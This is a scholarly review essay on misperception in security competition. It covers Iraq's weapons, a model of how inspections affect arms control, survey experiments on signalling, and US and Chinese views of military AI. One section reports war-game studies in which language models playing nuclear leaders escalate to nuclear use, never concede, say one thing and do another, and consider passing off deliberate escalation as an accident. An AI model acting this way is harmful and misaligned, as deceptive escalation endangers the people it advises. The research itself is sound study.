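American officials were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, but they may have been partly right about what Saddam wanted. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, concludes that he wanted to rebuild some of Iraq's weapons capabilities once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. The group, led by Charles Duelfer, searched for the weapons after the invasion and found no written plan to rebuild them. It relied partly on what Saddam's lieutenants had understood from years of working with him, and many of the detainees it interviewed feared prosecution.

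According to RFE/RL's report of his testimony, Duelfer also thought Saddam had deliberately kept Iran guessing about whether Iraq still had such weapons. Pauly finds no new evidence for this in the captured records and sees a simpler explanation in Iraq's fear of further punishment. In 1998 Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". He had less reason to mislead them than to mislead foreigners, though he evidently worried that even they might not believe him.

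Pauly blames the United States more than Braut-Hegghammer does. He argues that coercion requires a credible promise to stop punishing a state that complies. Iraq's leaders at first hoped that cooperation would end the sanctions, but by the end of 1995 they had largely concluded that it would not. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. The Iraqi leaders who expected no relief in return for full cooperation had therefore read American policy fairly well. Pauly acknowledges that his theory has difficulty explaining why Saddam readmitted inspectors in late 2002, when he still had little reason to expect relief.

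Accurate intelligence might not have prevented the Iraq War. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides scholars into a security school, which stresses the fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which stresses the wish to preserve and extend American power. The misjudgement of Iraq's weapons was central if the security school is right, but mattered much less if the hegemony school is. An essay at Duck of Minerva denies that misperception caused the war and argues that the United States acted rationally to stop a suspected nuclear programme, though a decision can be rational and still depend on a false belief.

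### When an agreement is possible

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to illustrate the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections good enough to show that a state is complying may also reveal how to attack it.

In the model, state A monitors state B, which may secretly try to arm. Each attempt costs B k and succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher if B admits inspectors. An agreement creates a surplus S because both states avoid the costs of arming and conflict. The discount factor δ measures how much the states value the next period compared with the present.

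The transparency requirement is that B must not gain by cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

W is the value to B of conflict once B has armed, and V is what B would get without an agreement. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, either because it has openly become stronger or because A has caught it trying. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

For example, with δ = 0.9, S = 1, W = 7, V = 4, k = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the agreement needs a detection probability of at least 36%. If B can arm faster, so that λ = 0.3, it needs about 70%. Agreements over weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much better monitoring.

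The security requirement is that A must not gain too much by exploiting what it learns:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is the value to A of attacking, or starting an arms race, after inspections have shown it B's weak points. The right side is the total value available from lasting peace, which is 10 in this example. The agreement has to divide that total so that A would rather keep the peace than exploit what it has learned, and B would rather keep admitting inspectors than expel them and arm. With the first set of numbers, X can be no higher than about 5.5. If inspections raise it to 6, no division of the benefits satisfies both states. (In the full model, a high X also changes the punishment for cheating, and with it the detection probability required.)

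In this model, if inspections reveal nothing useful for an attack, some level of monitoring will always make an agreement possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Distrust alone would therefore not prevent arms control.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory against several negotiations:

| Negotiation | Could rivals monitor from outside? | Risk from inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, ships were slow to build and hard to hide | Inspections not needed | Treaties without inspections |
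| Air and land forces, same period | No, civilian aircraft and conscripts were too easy to convert | High | No agreement |
| SALT I, ending in 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Inspections not needed | Agreement without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, launchers were mobile | High | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Low, after negotiators narrowed the inspections | Treaty with inspections |
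| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | High | No agreement |

Between the wars, the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would find how low its stocks had fallen, and a minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain feared that if France saw this, it might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The missile negotiations of the 1980s are a more useful test, because the two sides and the weapons stayed the same. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. In the later talks it proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their own military was resisting inspectors mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The sensor reduced the actual danger of inspections,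 and Soviet leaders also came to believe that the danger had been smaller than they thought. But Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trade-off.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but the calculation doesn't show that the trade-off caused all of that arming.

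Coe and Vaynman's model also leaves out much of what went wrong in Iraq. It assumes that both states know everything except whether B is secretly arming, so A knows the danger inspections pose to B and does not mistake B's fear for guilt. American officials largely failed to see this danger. The basic model also has no false alarms, though they say that a modest number would not change its main results. In Iraq, gaps in the records and obstructed visits were false alarms on a large scale. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off seems too confident, given that Albright had refused to promise sanctions relief even for full compliance.

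### Dual-use technology

Civilian uses make the trade-off worse. Almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that two features determine how much this hinders arms control: how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces.

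If military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which makes the model's transparency requirement harder to meet. If the technology is also used throughout industry and the military, a close look exposes many other secrets, which makes the security requirement harder to meet. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

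A battleship is easy to distinguish from a merchant ship, and an inspector can measure it without learning much about the rest of the navy. The fermenters that British and American experts saw at Biopreparat could have made vaccines or weapons, so the experts had to ask about staff, records and research plans. Widely used software and computing equipment may be even harder to inspect, which is one reason verifying agreements on AI is difficult.

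Arms control agreements depend on domestic politics as well as technology. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leaders, can make an agreement possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may then adopt lightly monitored treaties as a hedge, while those that had expected deception may take a chance on intensive inspections.

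### What inspectors could not settle

Inspections worked best for checking things that existed at a known place. In Iraq after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered centrifuge plans and a nuclear weapons research site, and Iraq admitted to both when they presented their evidence. But they could not prove that nothing remained elsewhere. Analysts who already thought Iraq was good at hiding things gave less weight to an empty building as evidence that it had disarmed.

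Even near-total access did not settle questions about intentions. After 2003 the Iraq Survey Group could go almost anywhere in Iraq, read captured files and question Saddam himself. It established that the weapons were gone, but it still had to interpret his ambitions, his past and the memories of frightened subordinates to judge what he would have done after sanctions ended.

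## Experiments and war games with people and language models

In small experiments, researchers randomly divide people into groups, give them the same story about a rival with one detail changed, and compare the groups' judgements. Historians cannot do this with real events, such as by rerunning the autumn of 1950 with American officials who respected Chinese infantry. Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, AI systems that generate text, because defence ministries and intelligence agencies have begun to explore using them to help with analysis and planning.

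### Taking the rival's perspective

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested whether the security dilemma eases when each side looks at the dispute from the other's point of view, as many scholars expect. They ran matching survey experiments on members of the public in China and the United States. Respondents in both countries reasoned in ways that feed the security dilemma, the Chinese respondents more strongly. Taking the rival's perspective changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation.

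This result makes sense because people who imagine a rival's thoughts have to draw on what they already believe about that rival. An American who thinks China wants to push the United States out of Asia will imagine a Chinese leader who wants exactly that, and may come away more alarmed. If she imagines a Chinese leader with American priorities, she is mirror-imaging. Either way, she has learned nothing new about China. Quek adds in a summary of the study that the exercise can backfire when people feel that the rival threatens their identity or goals.

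Abbe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a monograph on strategic competition with China. American observers tend to be egocentric when they take China's perspective, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial. Abbe still considers perspective-taking necessary, but wants the American government to train its staff more broadly to understand Chinese decisions.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* reports a survey of 4,788 Americans, some of whom were prompted to empathise with China or India. Empathy increased support for international cooperation, mainly among people with weak party attachments. The questions concerned climate change and nuclear weapons, where respondents could look for an outcome that helped both countries. That may be easier than empathising with a rival during a confrontation. *Patriotism or Pressure*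 (2025), which re-analyses Chinese and American experimental data, finds that perspective-taking made people less willing to escalate. It is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, so it casts some doubt on the pessimistic result but does not justify rejecting it.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable Is the Security Dilemma?*, tried to reduce threat perceptions more directly. In early 2020 and again in mid-2023, they prompted Chinese and American respondents to consider factors that theorists expect to ease fears, such as trade ties, nuclear weapons, and the difference between offensive and defensive arms. They also prompted some to consider that the security dilemma affects both sides. None of these prompts reduced people's fears much. However, a few sentences in a survey are a weak treatment for a long-held belief. Reagan changed his view of Soviet policy after several meetings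 with Gorbachev, and a survey cannot reproduce that kind of contact.

### Reading concessions and threats

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested whether a costly signal moves everyone who sees it in the same direction, as theory predicts. It used two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. People who had needed the least reassurance became the most trusting. Those who distrusted Iran tended to dismiss the signal, so the two groups ended up further apart.

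The analysts who disagreed about B's data centres illustrate this. When B admitted inspectors, the pessimist's probability that B was aggressive fell from 82% to 43%, and the optimist's from 22% to 4%. Both had assumed a 10% chance that an aggressive B would admit inspectors. If the pessimist instead decides that an aggressive B would probably find a way to fool the inspectors, and raises that chance to 50%, her estimate falls only to 79%. The gap between the analysts then widens from 60 percentage points before B admitted inspectors to 75 afterwards. Whether she is being unreasonable depends on why she chose 50%. She may know something about how easily inspectors can be fooled, or she may have picked the number to protect what she already believed.

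*Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) found a related asymmetry among Americans. They took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This supports Jervis's claim that people notice threats more readily than restraint. Kim attributes the asymmetry to negativity bias, the tendency to weigh bad news more heavily than good. It could also be partly sensible, because a hostile state might withdraw troops to lull its rival and send them back later, whereas a friendly state has few reasons to mobilise.

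People who send signals may overestimate how much they will influence the receivers. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016), participants randomly assigned a strong reason to stand firm were more willing to spend resources to prove it, but receivers did not back down as the senders expected. In later experiments, Quek (2021) found that high costs could make signals more credible. The two results are compatible, because a receiver can believe a threat and still refuse to yield, as China's leaders seem to have done in October 1950.

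Better signals would not always prevent conflict, because poor information is not its only cause. In the laboratory games reported in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015), players fought much more often when a rising side could not commit to keeping the current bargain. Private information had no significant effect on how often they fought. The result supports Fearon's account of a declining state that fights a rival it fully understands.

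### Automated threats and forces

A threat may be more believable if the person who makes it can no longer call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, tested this with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Their scenario involved a Russian invasion of Estonia and a nuclear threat. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. But they had been told that the system was automated, while a real government would have to convince its rival of this, and the rival might think it was bluffing. Automation also makes an accidental war more likely.

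RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in East Asia between forces that combined people and autonomous systems. The players changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. The researchers also thought that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. One game cannot show how likely such escalation is, but it suggests that changing a machine's autonomy could fail as a signal, because a rival can see a warship arrive but cannot easily see a changed setting in its software.

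### From survey respondents to leaders

Most participants in these experiments will never decide whether to go to war, but this may matter less than it seems. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) compared 162 treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences between the two groups. The results show that officials and citizens respond similarly to the same survey questions, but they are weaker evidence of how either group would respond to a real war.

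In an experiment reported in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon asked members of the Israeli parliament to judge another state's resolve. Public threats and expensive military preparations both convinced them. How much depended on each politician's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or political experience. A government trying to predict how its signal will be read may therefore learn more from the recipient's views than from his or her career.

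Leaders also consult advisers, who could correct their errors or reinforce them. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices, such as assuming that a rival acted on purpose, and that diverse groups did no better.

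In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people favour retaliation and the deterrence model when they rely on intuition, and diplomacy when they think carefully. Their evidence includes an experiment on time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts by American officials. If they are right, leaders are most likely to use the deterrence model in a crisis, when they have the least time to check whether it fits the rival.

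The size of an effect in a survey may still be a poor guide to its size in a crisis. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) found in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* that treatments had weaker effects when the scenario contained more background detail. Real crises have far more detail than any survey. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the existence and direction of a bias than of how much it would change a government's decision.

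### A nuclear crisis played by language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. One power, State Alpha, had better technology and a cautious, image-conscious president. The other, State Beta, had a larger army and an unpredictable premier with a high tolerance for risk. Twelve games had a deadline.

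On each turn, a model assessed the situation and the rival's credibility, then forecast the rival's next move. Next it announced a move, which Payne calls the signal, and separately chose its actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. According to the detailed account of the design, neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over.

The models could choose from thirty moves. Payne gave each move a number that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Major conventional operations counted as 80, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons as 450, and a threat of strategic nuclear attack as 850. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

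| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Moves that matched the signal | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Average forecast error, no deadline | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Average bias of forecasts | 6 points too high | 43 points too low | 55 points too high |

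Claude was consistent overall, but less so at higher levels of escalation. Its moves matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels, but it went further than it had announced in 70% of moves between 200 and 500 on the scale and in 60% of moves above 500. Its rivals did not adjust, although they could see the record of past turns.

The forecast errors are hard to judge from the averages alone because the scale is uneven. An error of 85 points may matter little near the top of the scale, but near the bottom it is almost the distance between major conventional operations and nuclear posturing. All three models made larger errors when they underestimated a rival, averaging 135 points for GPT-5.2, 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini.

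### Restraint taken for weakness

The most serious misreadings came as deadlines approached. In one game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude wrote that its rival's "resolve may be cracking". Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of another game. It predicted a large conventional attack, noting that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign.

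In both games the circumstances had changed. GPT-5.2's restraint in the middle of a game was much better evidence of what it would do while it still had time to recover than of what it would do when the next turn would make defeat final. The CIA made a comparable error in October 1950, when it inferred from China's inaction in August that China would probably stay out.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint to surprise its opponent, though he allows that this may not have been deliberate. There is little evidence in the record of deliberate deception. On the final turn of its game with Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled exactly the move it chose, an expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini was surprised partly because the rules hid that signal from it until it was too late.

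An accident then turned this campaign into all-out nuclear war. The same happened in a second game, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning. Payne writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war in these games, but in his main text he repeatedly attributes both cases to accidents. Gemini had forecast a nuclear threat in the second game. Because a final warning is a kind of threat, Gemini may have read GPT-5.2's intention fairly well and failed to foresee only the accident, though Payne counts the forecast among its failures.

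The evidence that deadlines matter comes from a small number of games. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in its eight deadline games about 3% of the time. This is suggestive, but the calculation treats the games as independent. A more serious problem, which it does not account for, is that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as the fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he therefore cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios.

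### Projection and similar players

Payne's clearest case of mirror-imaging came in a game without a deadline. Claude kept escalating further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude either could not foresee how others would read its moves or could not control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 did not mention that Claude might be escalating deliberately, and lost decisively. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 usually kept its own moves close to its signals and treated it as a mistake when a rival did not.

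The error was not universal. On turn 19 of a game in the same type of scenario, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival would jump to higher levels of escalation whenever that suited it. Payne says the models' descriptions of one another emerged organically, but some probably came from the script. For instance, when GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, it cited the "leadership profile", and Payne had scripted one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

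The games between copies of one model are relevant to Twomey's theory because both players had the same habits. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Claude gave its copy high ratings for credibility, so disbelief does not explain the escalation. There was only one game per model, so this is little more than an anecdote, but like the 1967 war, it suggests that similar doctrines do not prevent fighting.

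### Accidents and concessions

Each nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of an accident that escalated it by one to three steps. The side that made the move learned that the escalation was unintended, but its rival saw only the more aggressive move. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

In 1941, officials in Washington forgot that General Short did not have all the information they had. The models took into account that their rival lacked the crucial fact, and sometimes treated this as an advantage. Claude considered using an accident as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Gemini, after an accident, proposed to "leverage this 'madman' perception" to secure its territorial gains. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often a model tried to profit from an accident or to explain it. But they suggest that a rival may struggle to judge intent from whether it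 receives an explanation, because a government that escalated on purpose could also claim an accident, and one that had a real accident might prefer to keep quiet.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest move any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all moves. The rival de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included threats and attacks.

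Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. The rules partly explain it, since a player that escalated less than its rival lost territory and no ending rewarded both sides for peace. In several scenarios, the players were also told that backing down would damage their credibility around the world. People might also have conceded rarely under those rules, but the tournament had no human players for comparison.

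### Language models as advisers

As Payne says, nobody proposes to let these models decide on nuclear war. The games are also poor evidence of how states behave, because the players were language models prompted to act as characters in 21 games, and the models' makers have since released newer ones. The results matter more for officials who might ask a language model what a rival is likely to do or how to respond.

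*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and older OpenAI models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they shifted when details of the scenario changed. Telling a model that the people it was simulating were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious weakness in a tool for studying misperception, because such research depends on the differences between decision-makers.

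*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios and asked every version of each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers and nuclear use in less than 2%. By contrast, 95% of Payne's games included tactical nuclear use. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so newer models cannot be the only reason for the difference. Each question in the benchmark stood alone, whereas a long game gives a player many chances to use a nuclear weapon, and Payne's rules also rewarded escalation.

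Asking again often changed the advice. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, a Chinese model, this mix of nuclear and non-nuclear advice occurred on 42% of the prompts. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. The fixed list of answers also kept models from proposing some ideas. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of the 24 answers on arms control, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. Payne's models might similarly have bargained more if their list of options had included a trade.

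Small changes in instructions can also affect how much a language model escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran an earlier war game with a small model, Mistral-7B, in which eight fictional countries interacted for 14 days. They ran each version ten times. Adding a short summary of research on escalation, including a warning that adversaries may see offensive capabilities as threatening, reduced the average escalation score by only 8%. Telling the model to write down strategies for de-escalation reduced it by 57%. The model therefore responded much more to a request for a calmer policy than to an explanation of how rivals misread each other. A user who wanted a tougher policy could presumably get one the same way, in which case the model's answer would reflect the user's request more than the rival's intentions.

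The name of the country also affected the answers in the benchmark. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. In a sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those for China cited its declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The policy is relevant, but citing it does not show whether China would keep to it in a war, which is what an official would most need to know.

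## What American and Chinese texts say about the aims of AI programmes

A government can publish a policy sincerely and still act differently in a war, which makes it hard for American and Chinese analysts to judge each other's plans for AI. They read strategies, speeches, military journals and advertisements for suppliers to work out what the other side's military wants AI to do in battle. They also argue about whether China's leaders see advanced AI as a race for dominance, as many American politicians do.

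### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese doctrine divides the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) into three overlapping phases: mechanisation, which adds advanced machinery; informatisation, which connects forces through networks and data; and intelligentisation, which brings in AI and related technologies. President Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentisation in 2017. The PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentised war, so foreign analysts have to infer much of the detail. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, considers the PLA's vagueness deliberate.

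*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sees "system destruction" as China's main theory of war. The PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts, and AI would help find the weak points. The American theory of victory that Twomey described also aimed at paralysis, so the two militaries' doctrines seem much closer than they were in 1950. Some of the resemblance may come from American analysts describing the PLA in terms they already know, but Chinese officers have also studied and copied American ideas.

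One difference is that the PLA distrusts its own officers' judgement. Many militaries are buying AI systems to help commanders make decisions, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values them partly as a remedy for this weakness.

American documents have no exact equivalent of intelligentisation. Chinese writers often treat the Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel introduced in late 2014, as the counterpart. They understood it as a plan to use AI and other new technology to preserve the American lead over China and Russia. The United States has also published limits on military AI. Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it subjects some weapons to senior review before development and again before use.

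In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, Qi Haotian accepts that the directive is a real restraint. But he thinks the military competition is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because each country wants to use AI to change the balance in its own favour. If he is right, even understanding each other's aims accurately would not reassure them.

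### Chinese writers on American military AI

Several researchers have tried to learn what Chinese officers, engineers and scholars think by reading what they write for one another. The main studies are *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, from Lancaster University, and two from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one of them by Bresnick.

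| Study | Chinese articles examined | Published | Finding about the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 with "intelligent" and "military" in the title | 1988–2022 | It is China's main benchmark and model |
| CSET | 58 on AI and future weapons | 2016–2020 | Authors tend to overestimate its military AI |
| Bresnick | 130 on military AI, of which 59 discuss obstacles | 2020–2022 | Many authors think China is behind |

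The Lancaster study covered all 140 matching articles in CNKI, China's largest academic database. Its researchers reviewed the articles, which totalled more than 800,000 characters, and used software to count words and find which ones appeared next to "USA". Ninety of the articles (64%) mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined.

These numbers measure attention rather than motive. The researchers did not count how many articles gave the United States as the reason for China to catch up, and a writer could mention the country simply because it publishes the most about military AI. They rely on quotations for evidence of motive. Wang Li, of a Chinese defence electronics company, wrote that the United States was trying to widen the gap and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, argued that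 an army could catch up in mechanisation by buying new equipment, but that an army that fell behind in AI might never recover, because in a war it might not have time.

The timing offers some further support. Chinese military writers showed little interest in the subject until 2015, soon after Hagel's announcement. Their interest grew much stronger after 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a leading player of the board game Go. But AlphaGo was a civilian achievement that would probably have interested military engineers whatever Washington intended.

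For several years, influential people in both the United States and China believed that the other country was ahead in AI. CSET found that Chinese experts sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American forces. It compared their fears to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Many Americans thought China was ahead, and in 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief said that China had already won the AI battle.

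Twomey expected militaries to underrate forces built on an unfamiliar doctrine, but here both sides seem to have overrated a rival with rather similar ideas. This doesn't refute him, because he expected the worst errors where doctrines differ most. The overrating is more like the British fear of German bombers in the 1930s, which served the RAF's interests. Similarly, a defence engineer who describes American progress as alarming is also making a case for his own research budget.

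Researchers disagree about whether Chinese writers want China to catch up with the United States or overtake it. The Lancaster study concludes that they were mainly trying to narrow the gap. Bresnick finds that they saw a chance to catch up or move ahead, and quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who called intelligentisation a rare opportunity to overtake competitors "on the curve". A country would begin by catching up whether it wanted superiority or only wanted to stop being vulnerable, so articles by people who felt behind cannot settle the question. The studies agree that Chinese writers felt behind, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the Lancaster study and Bresnick's used the same database for overlapping years.

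Many of the writers Bresnick studied also doubted that China's military AI was trustworthy, and complained about poor data, sensors and testing. Since open criticism of the PLA could damage a career, he took a recommendation to improve something as evidence that the writer thought it was weak. This is sensible, but it probably makes the writers seem more worried than they were, because people also recommend improvements to things that work well.

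### What the Chinese military tries to buy

Procurement documents are useful evidence of a military's aims because they show what it is offering to pay for. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 public requests that the PLA issued to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. These included requests for software to help choose targets, combine data from many sensors, and create and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at distances of over 200 miles. Many were for technology to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites.

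Some American submarines carry nuclear missiles, so an American planner could see China's interest in finding them as a threat to the force that guarantees retaliation. But China would also want to find submarines that might attack its ships. According to Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, Chinese analysts likewise worry that American AI could locate China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, and help missile defences stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Each side might therefore see its own sensors as a precaution and the other's as preparation for an attack.

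The requests contain few clues about which of these readings is right. They show what some PLA offices wanted, but not whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think many were experiments. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes an earlier study of 2,857 contract awards from the same two years, which are closer to actual purchases than requests are. The study found that established defence companies still led, but newer suppliers were also important.

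The total of 9,000 is also easy to misunderstand, because Probasco and colleagues counted anything that might support AI or autonomous systems, including virtual reality equipment and smart manufacturing. They used a language model to help select and translate the documents, then checked the original Chinese of those they analysed. Other researchers cannot easily repeat this check, because the documents are no longer online and are not individually identified in the report.

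Some requests were for systems to scan news and social media worldwide and predict political events. Probasco and colleagues warn that if Chinese leaders came to rely on such systems, the United States would have to rethink how it sends signals. An American president who moves an aircraft carrier as a warning would need to consider how Chinese software would classify the movement. Its classification could be hard to predict, as the language models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their advice when asked the same question again.

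### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American officials often describe AI as a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a proposal by the head of the AI company Anthropic to slow development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins".

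These statements are more ambiguous than they sound. The commission only makes recommendations, and a president who wants to win AI might be thinking of markets and jobs. The administration also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would probably not have allowed these sales if it were convinced that the first country to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that even the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

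Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear to be racing, at least in public, as they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that help them compete. This is a good reason to distrust what those companies say about China, but it isn't evidence of what China wants.

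Chinese policy documents provide more direct evidence. Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He describes China's approach as spreading AI through industry and public administration, with policies such as the "AI + Manufacturing" plan of January 2026. He thinks the United States concentrates its resources on building more capable models and treats AGI as the final goal. But he also calls the Chinese approach a path towards AGI, so even by his account China may want the same technology and expect to reach it differently.

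Lu's history of American policy treats the acts of different administrations and companies as one strategy, which shows how easily a reader can find a plan in a rival's documents. He writes that the United States began systematically preparing for AGI in 2016, with the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. But that report said that general AI was at least decades away and that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Lu also presents the Stargate data centre project as the cornerstone of an executive order from January 2025. President Biden signed that order in his last week in office, while Stargate is a private venture that President Trump announced after succeeding him.

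American analysts have made a similar mistake about China. According to the Lancaster study, they often reduce China's AI strategy to a top-down geopolitical masterplan. They usually cite the plan of July 2017, which aims to make China a leading AI power by 2030. Yet some foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled American strategy papers published the year before. Some Americans read the plan as a bid for dominance, but its ideas may have been copied from their own government.

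The best public evidence for a race concerns Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. The Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* states that Chinese labs are as focused on superintelligence as American ones, but gives no source. Neither country's companies speak for its government, though Chinese companies have less freedom to defy theirs.

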